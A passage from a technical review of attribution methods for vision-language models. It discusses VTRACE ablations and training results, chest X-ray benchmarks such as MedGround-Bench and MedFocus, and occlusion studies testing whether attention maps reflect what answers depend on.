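Yuan and colleagues removed one part of VTRACE at a time:

| Version | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Joint: insertion | Joint: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without calibration | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

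Most of the benefit comes from the indirect paths. Adding up paths also improved IFR, which suggests that the idea doesn't depend on VTRACE's particular matrix.

Calibration raised joint insertion by only 0.008 and lowered joint deletion by 0.013. The effect may be small because including all paths had already corrected most of the imbalance between image and text. The test may also be insensitive to how a ranking mixes patches and words, as long as the best of each are near the top.

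Even this small gain comes partly from the similarity between calibration and evaluation, which both remove tokens and measure the probability of the same response. They aren't identical, since calibration replaces image tokens with padding while the test blurs the photograph. The similarity also can't explain VTRACE's lead on image tokens alone, because calibration doesn't change how those tokens are ranked.

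The overlap matters more for a second measure in the study, which also checks whether the size of the scores matches the size of the changes in probability. Compared with the best alternatives, VTRACE reduced the deletion error on this measure by 29.6% in joint rankings and by 7.7% for image tokens alone. Calibration uses the measured effects of masking to set the image and text totals, so an advantage on this measure is partly expected.

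### The whole response as the target

In the main tests, the explanation covers the whole written response, so the wording counts as well as the answer. Suppose that hiding the bus lowers the probability of the final "red" in a 200-token response from 0.90 to 0.10 but leaves the other 199 tokens unchanged. The geometric mean of the token probabilities falls by only about 1%. A region that slightly affects the phrasing of many sentences could therefore have a larger effect than one that determines the answer.

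Explaining only the final answer has the opposite problem, as with "bananas" after "banana tree". When the test blurs the bus, the answer hardly changes because the model's input still includes "its paint is red". If the target is the whole response, the test also measures the drop in the probability of the earlier "red".

A more direct test would hide the highest-ranked image regions, let the model write new reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Dong and colleagues' blocking experiment also regenerates text, but it blocks attention to tokens instead of hiding parts of an image. Generating new responses would take more computation. Some answers would also change by chance, so the test would need to compare these results with those from hiding random regions of the same size.

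The examples in which VTRACE explains only the final answer are encouraging. When Qwen3-VL-8B calculated a parallelogram's perimeter, VTRACE's highest-ranked patches covered the labels "23 ft" and "16 ft", while IFR's were mostly along the image border. In a question about which ball was closest to a snooker player, however, VTRACE also highlighted the dark background above the table. Yuan and colleagues suggest the method can miss important regions when the written reasoning doesn't clearly mention them. This is a serious limitation if a model's reasoning leaves out the evidence that determined its answer.

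### Using the scores in training

Yuan and colleagues also used VTRACE to train Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and rewards the better ones. GRPO normally weights every token equally, but they gave the 40% of response tokens with the highest VTRACE scores a weight of 1.5 and left the rest at 1. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 60.19% before training, 63.99% after ordinary GRPO and 65.27% with VTRACE. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on MMMU and MathVision but fell slightly on MathVista and MMMU-Pro.

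The VTRACE experiments did not include a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so some of the gain could come from weighting tokens unevenly, regardless of which tokens are chosen. Dong and colleagues made this comparison when they used the same recipe with FlowTracer. On a 4-billion-parameter text model with short responses, average accuracy was 37.1% with ordinary GRPO, 37.2% with random tokens and 39.4% with FlowTracer's tokens. Uneven weighting alone is therefore unlikely to explain VTRACE's gain either, although the models and tasks differ.

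The training result is still weak evidence about image attribution, because it uses scores for generated tokens, not for image patches. High-scoring tokens can also help training for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning. Dong and colleagues got most of their improvement, reaching 38.8% accuracy, by giving extra weight only to punctuation and other structural tokens.

### Several images and longer tasks

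Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE only on questions about images, and list multi-image reasoning, long documents and multi-step agents as untested. Tracing indirect paths should be especially useful for agents, since an agent might read a screenshot, write a note and use that note 20 steps later. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that this works for text conversations. On simulated customer-service tasks, tracing each turn back through earlier ones raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%.

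With several images, VTRACE would also need a different calibration. It currently multiplies all image scores by the same number, so it can't correct the balance between a screenshot that determined the answer and one that had no effect. Treating each image as a separate player would solve this, but exact Shapley values for the text and five images would require testing 64 combinations of inputs instead of four.

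## Testing the methods on chest X-rays

Deletion and insertion tests change the image much as masking methods do, so they tend to favour those methods. A more independent test would establish which part of an image an answer depended on before researchers apply any attribution method. Chest X-rays make this possible. In several public collections, radiologists have marked where each finding appears, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. Researchers can then use an image editor to remove the finding from the marked region, leaving a realistic X-ray, and check whether the model's answer changes.

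Two studies used X-rays to compare attribution methods with causal evidence. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested 11 methods on regions they had checked by editing. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid each small square of an X-ray in turn and compared the effects with heat maps.

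### Removing a finding from an X-ray

The first study edits X-rays with RadEdit, a diffusion model that Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) built to test medical image models. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. RadEdit first converts an X-ray into a series of noise patterns from which it could rebuild the original. It then rebuilds the image from a new description, such as one saying that the finding is absent. The description affects only the area inside an edit mask. The surroundings can still change slightly so that the edges look natural, unless a second "keep mask" holds them fixed.

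The keep mask is useful because some findings usually appear together. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain. An editor that has learned this connection may remove the drain along with the air, which would hide a classifier's reliance on the drain. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed only the air, a classifier still predicted a pneumothorax because it had been detecting the drain.

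### Three filters

Xiong and colleagues started with 6,170 questions from three collections: Chest ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Each question asks whether there is evidence of a particular finding, and the correct answer is always "yes". They kept a question for a given model only if it passed three filters:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit removes the finding from the marked region.
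3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit edits everything outside that region, first to remove the finding and then to remove any abnormality.

They applied the filters to six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a medical model based on Gemma 3. This left 1,880 samples in which the models answered directly and 2,060 in which they reasoned first. These 3,940 samples form MedGround-Bench. Each sample pairs a question with a model, so the same X-ray can appear several times.

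The filters removed about 95% of the original pairs. Among direct answers, 9.1% of MedGemma-4B's questions remained, but only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Most of Qwen's questions were removed because it answered them wrong. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% passed all three filters. A model that tends to answer "yes" gets many of these questions right without using the finding, which may explain part of the gap. In other cases, the model may have used evidence outside the marked region, or the edit may have left some of the evidence.

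### Eleven methods on the same regions

To score a heat map, Xiong and colleagues kept the brightest 10% of its non-zero pixels, drew a box around each connected group and compared the boxes with the marked region. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the boxes cover. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area, as in the tests of TAM. The table shows some of the results for direct answers, including those for MedFocus, the researchers' own method.

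| Method | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | ImaGenome overlap | VinDr-CXR overlap | PadChest-GR overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 13% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Best attention head | 48% | 19% | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | 46% | 13% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 100% | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Boxes written by the model | 15% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 8% |
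| RISE | 50% | 24% | 19% | 10% | 17% |
| Occlusion | 60% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| MedFocus | 65% | 80% | 54% | 15% | 33% |

Attention rollout found almost none of the marked regions. Gradient-weighted attention, which is closely related to the 2021 relevancy rules, covered nearly all of them, but its boxes seem to have covered almost the whole X-ray, so its overlap is roughly the share of the image that the marked region occupies. That was still the best overlap of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, so highlighting the entire image would have done about as well as any of them on those datasets.

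The fixed threshold disadvantaged some methods. The average ImaGenome region covers about 39% of the image, and the brightest 10% of pixels can't cover that much unless the boxes around them add a lot of area. So Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold for three methods, separately for each model, on 144 other questions. Average overlap rose from 14% to 25% for the best attention head, from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. Gradient-weighted attention averages about 26% over the same samples, so tuning only raised the three methods to the overlap that highlighting everything achieves, although the tuned methods were somewhat more precise.

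Other settings also limited the masking methods. Occlusion and RISE both hid squares 8 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide. At that image size, one image token in Gemma 3 and MedGemma covers a square 14 pixels wide, so each hidden square had only about a third of the area of a token's square. RISE also used 64 random masks per image, while *AnswerMap* gives 4,000 to 8,000 as typical. Larger squares and more masks might have given better results.

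The boxes that the models wrote themselves can be wrong for a different reason, which is that a model can recognise something without being able to give its coordinates. *AnswerMap* tested this with the medical model Lingshu-7B on ordinary photographs. When asked to point to an object, the model gave unusable coordinates in 30% of cases and located the object correctly in 47%. A location calculated from its yes-or-no answers about strips of the image was correct in 58% of cases.

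### MedFocus

MedFocus hides whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. It uses 11 regions, including each lung, the outline of the heart and the collarbones, plus four left-right pairs such as both lungs together. To find them in a new X-ray, it matches the image to a normal one whose regions are already known, then refines the outlines with MedSAM, a model that segments medical images. The matching step, called unbalanced optimal transport, lets regions grow or shrink, because disease can change their size.

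The method then covers each region's box in black and uses teacher forcing to measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. For region $c$, the score is

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\!\big(0,\; \log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid X_c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $X$ is the original input and $X_c$ is the input with the region hidden. Suppose a model says that the heart is enlarged, and "yes" has a probability of 0.80. If hiding the heart lowers this to 0.20, the heart scores log 4, or about 1.39. If hiding the left lung lowers it to 0.70, the lung scores 0.13. MedFocus would select the heart and return its name and its box. If no region lowers the answer's probability by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image.

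MedFocus had the best overlap on all three collections. In a subset of the samples, hiding the selected region left the original answer with an average probability of 0.22, compared with 0.57 after hiding a region of the same size elsewhere. MedFocus also had the best overlap on 303 additional samples from Lingshu-7B.

It did less well when the models reasoned before answering and each method had to explain the whole response. Its average overlap was still 53% on ImaGenome, but the published scores for each model average about 10% on VinDr-CXR and 27% on PadChest-GR, compared with 15% and 33% for direct answers. Scores for some other methods also fell. GradCAM++, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients, went from 31% to 24% on ImaGenome. The direct-answer and reasoning sets contain different questions, so these differences don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

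MedFocus also selected broader areas for written reasoning. On ImaGenome, its selection included the left lung in 87% of samples, compared with 75% for direct answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models use broader evidence when they reason. The formula could also contribute, because it adds up every fall in probability and ignores every rise. Small random changes therefore accumulate over a long response, and hiding a large area probably causes more of them.

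Scores for individual words can show changes within a response that a single map for the whole response would hide. In one response about an enlarged heart, the early words depended mostly on the lungs, while later, more specific phrases depended on the heart.

### An advantage for whole regions

MedFocus has an advantage on ImaGenome because its 11 regions come from that collection. In *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) used software to locate whole anatomical regions and to extract findings from radiologists' written reports, then linked each finding to the region the report mentioned. Clinicians checked the results for 500 patients, but radiologists were not asked to draw a box around each finding. If a report mentions a small shadow in the left lung, the marked region may therefore be the entire lung, which is the kind of box MedFocus produces.

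MedFocus's lead over the best existing method was 15 percentage points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and only 1 on VinDr-CXR, where radiologists marked the findings themselves and many boxes are small. The matching regions therefore probably explain part of its success, but the PadChest-GR result suggests they don't explain all of it. Using the same editor as the benchmark doesn't explain it either, since average overlap fell from 38% to 32% when Xiong and colleagues replaced the black boxes in MedFocus with RadEdit's edits.

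Overlap also penalises methods that highlight only part of a region. The filters show that an answer depends on something inside the marked region, but the model may use only a small part of it. If it uses a quarter of the region and a method highlights exactly that quarter, precision is 100% but recall and overlap are both 25%. Precision is therefore a fairer measure of whether the highlighted pixels are in the right place:

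| Method | ImaGenome precision | VinDr-CXR precision | PadChest-GR precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (approximate) | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Attention rollout | 13% | 2% | 9% |
| Best attention head | 48% | 11% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 46% | 15% | 34% |
| Occlusion | 60% | 22% | 44% |
| MedFocus | 65% | 16% | 41% |

The first row shows how often a random point would land in the marked region, estimated from the results for gradient-weighted attention. Occlusion was more precise than MedFocus on two of the three collections, even though its squares were very small. Attention rollout did worse than random points on all three. The best attention head did better than chance, but the researchers needed X-rays with marked regions to choose it.

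The small number of remaining samples also limits what the benchmark can test. It covers only correct answers that depended on a marked region, but people often want attribution when an answer is wrong or may depend on something irrelevant. The third filter removes some answers that depended on evidence both inside and outside the region. For example, it can be hard to tell whether a heart is enlarged without comparing its width with that of the chest.

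### Hiding one square at a time

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, Qwen3-VL-8B, and two X-ray models (LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent). They also tested two ordinary image classifiers trained on X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, to check that the tests could detect good heat maps. They did not filter their questions by whether the marked region had determined the answer.

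The first tests compared attribution maps with radiologists' markings. On 637 PadChest cases, the brightest parts of MedGemma's attention map covered the true box slightly less (a coverage score of 0.037) than they covered three kinds of control box in the wrong place (0.042 to 0.052). On CheXlocalize, where radiologists had outlined ten conditions in 643 cases, no attribution method for the vision-language models put more than 22% of its total score inside the outlines.

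Both classifiers passed the localisation tests on CheXlocalize. Their Grad-CAM heat maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did on every measure. The best MedGemma maps also beat shuffled maps on at least one measure for eight of the ten conditions, which narrows the contrast with the classifiers. In a separate insertion test, DenseNet121's map scored 0.690, while a random order scored 0.666. These results show that the tests can detect useful maps, but they don't show that the classifiers' maps are highly accurate.

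For the causal test, the researchers divided each X-ray into a 16-by-16 grid, with one square for each of MedGemma's image tokens. As in occlusion, they filled each square with grey and measured how much the model's margin for its original answer fell. They calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the attention map. The correlation would be 1 if the squares had the same order when ranked by attention as when ranked by effect, and −1 if the order were exactly reversed.

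| Model | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 0.061 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.061 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | – |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | – |

On PadChest, squares that received more attention tended to have slightly smaller effects in MedGemma and Qwen3-VL. The fine-tuned versions answered more consistently when a question was reworded, but the most consistent version also had the most negative correlation between attention and effect. Consistent answers are therefore not a sign that a model's attention map is faithful.

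On PadChest, only LLaVA-RAD had a positive rank correlation between attention and effects, but it hardly used the images. Its answer was the same without the image 99.1% of the time. A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so effects of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 count the same as effects of 1, 2 and 3. LLaVA-RAD's correlation could therefore be positive even though the effects were too small to matter.

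Other methods did no better on PadChest. When the researchers ignored the sign of each effect, the correlations for the original MedGemma were −0.26 for both attention and attention rollout, −0.24 for attention multiplied by its gradient, and −0.28 for integrated gradients. The correlation for RISE was close to zero.

CheXagent doesn't provide the necessary attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan instead hid the whole box marked by the radiologist and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the marked box lowered the margin by 0.57 more than hiding the random region did. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04, which could be due to chance. So a model can depend on the marked regions in one dataset without clearly doing so in another.

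### Small correlations and redundant evidence

MedGemma's attention map seems to have revealed very little about which individual squares mattered. Its correlations changed sign between PadChest and VinDr-CXR. The negative correlations are also too small to show that attention reliably highlights the wrong places, since with a rank correlation of −0.1, one ranking explains only about 1% of the variation in the other.

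The comparison also assumes that hiding one square shows how important it is. This can fail when the evidence is redundant, as with the photograph of two dogs. Fluid around a lung can cover many squares, and hiding one of them may barely change the answer. An attention map that correctly highlighted the fluid would then look wrong.

The Qwen3-VL results may be an example. The radiologists' boxes received 20% of the model's attention but accounted for only 3% of the total effect of hiding squares one at a time. The model may have mainly used evidence outside the boxes, or it may have used evidence inside them that was still available when only one square was hidden. Hiding the whole box, as the researchers did for CheXagent, would help distinguish these explanations.

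The grey fill could also affect the results. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, so a grey square changes them more than it changes areas that are already grey. The researchers tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them, so the choice of grey is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is informative. Redundancy within a finding is a smaller problem for Xiong and colleagues because they edited the whole marked region at once. Few samples passed their filters, but Sadanandan and Behzadan avoided that problem because they didn't require the marked region to determine the answer. Both studies found that attention rollout was a poor guide, and neither found strong results for integrated gradients. Raw attention was slightly informative in some tests and misleading in others.

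The two studies don't establish how well masking works compared with the other methods, because one used a weak version of occlusion and the other used occlusion as the reference. RISE did poorly in both, but neither used the thousands of masks it normally requires.

### Photographs and larger models

The closest comparison with photographs is Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*. They used an image editor to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs, creating 1,306 altered versions. Several models then described each version five times. The researchers converted the descriptions to vectors and measured an object's importance by how much the descriptions changed:

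$$\mathrm{importance}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos(d_j, d'_k)$$

Here $d_j$ and $d'_k$ are the vectors for descriptions of the original and the altered photograph. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the rank correlation with importance was −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for a method that combines the two. This test removes whole objects, so redundancy between parts of the same object can't explain the result. But Wen and colleagues scored each object by its brightest point in the map for any word of a description, so one visual sink token on an unimportant object could move that object to the top of the ranking.

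Attention can still be more useful on photographs than on X-rays. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight medical models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, on about 28,000 questions involving marked regions in medical images. In all eight, attention matched the marked regions less closely than on ordinary photographs. The general model LLaVA-1.5 showed the same difference, so medical training is unlikely to be the cause. The study measured agreement with human markings, not faithfulness, but its results are a good reason not to assume that attention is equally poor on every kind of image.

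Even in photographs, the marked object may not contain all the evidence. Kumar S and colleagues found a weak relationship between a token's effect and its overlap with the object, and this result held across two kinds of image corruption and several random seeds. A benchmark like MedGround-Bench for photographs would therefore need to repeat the editing checks instead of relying on existing object boxes.

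Masking results seem to carry over better across model sizes. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on questions about text, removing the regions that occlusion ranked highest changed 45% of Qwen3-VL-30B's correct answers, compared with 49% for the 4B version. Removing random regions changed 7% of the larger model's answers. But text is an easy case for this test, because hiding a few letters can remove evidence that appears nowhere else.

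The X-ray results don't show a consistent effect of model size. MedFocus's overlap on ImaGenome rose from 39% with Gemma3-4B to 44% with Gemma3-12B, but fell from 50% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 48% with the 7B version. Medical training seemed to matter more, since overlap was 58% with MedGemma-4B. None of these models is close in size or ability to the strongest current systems. But the three filters need only images and answers, so researchers could apply them to closed models and use the remaining questions to test masking methods.
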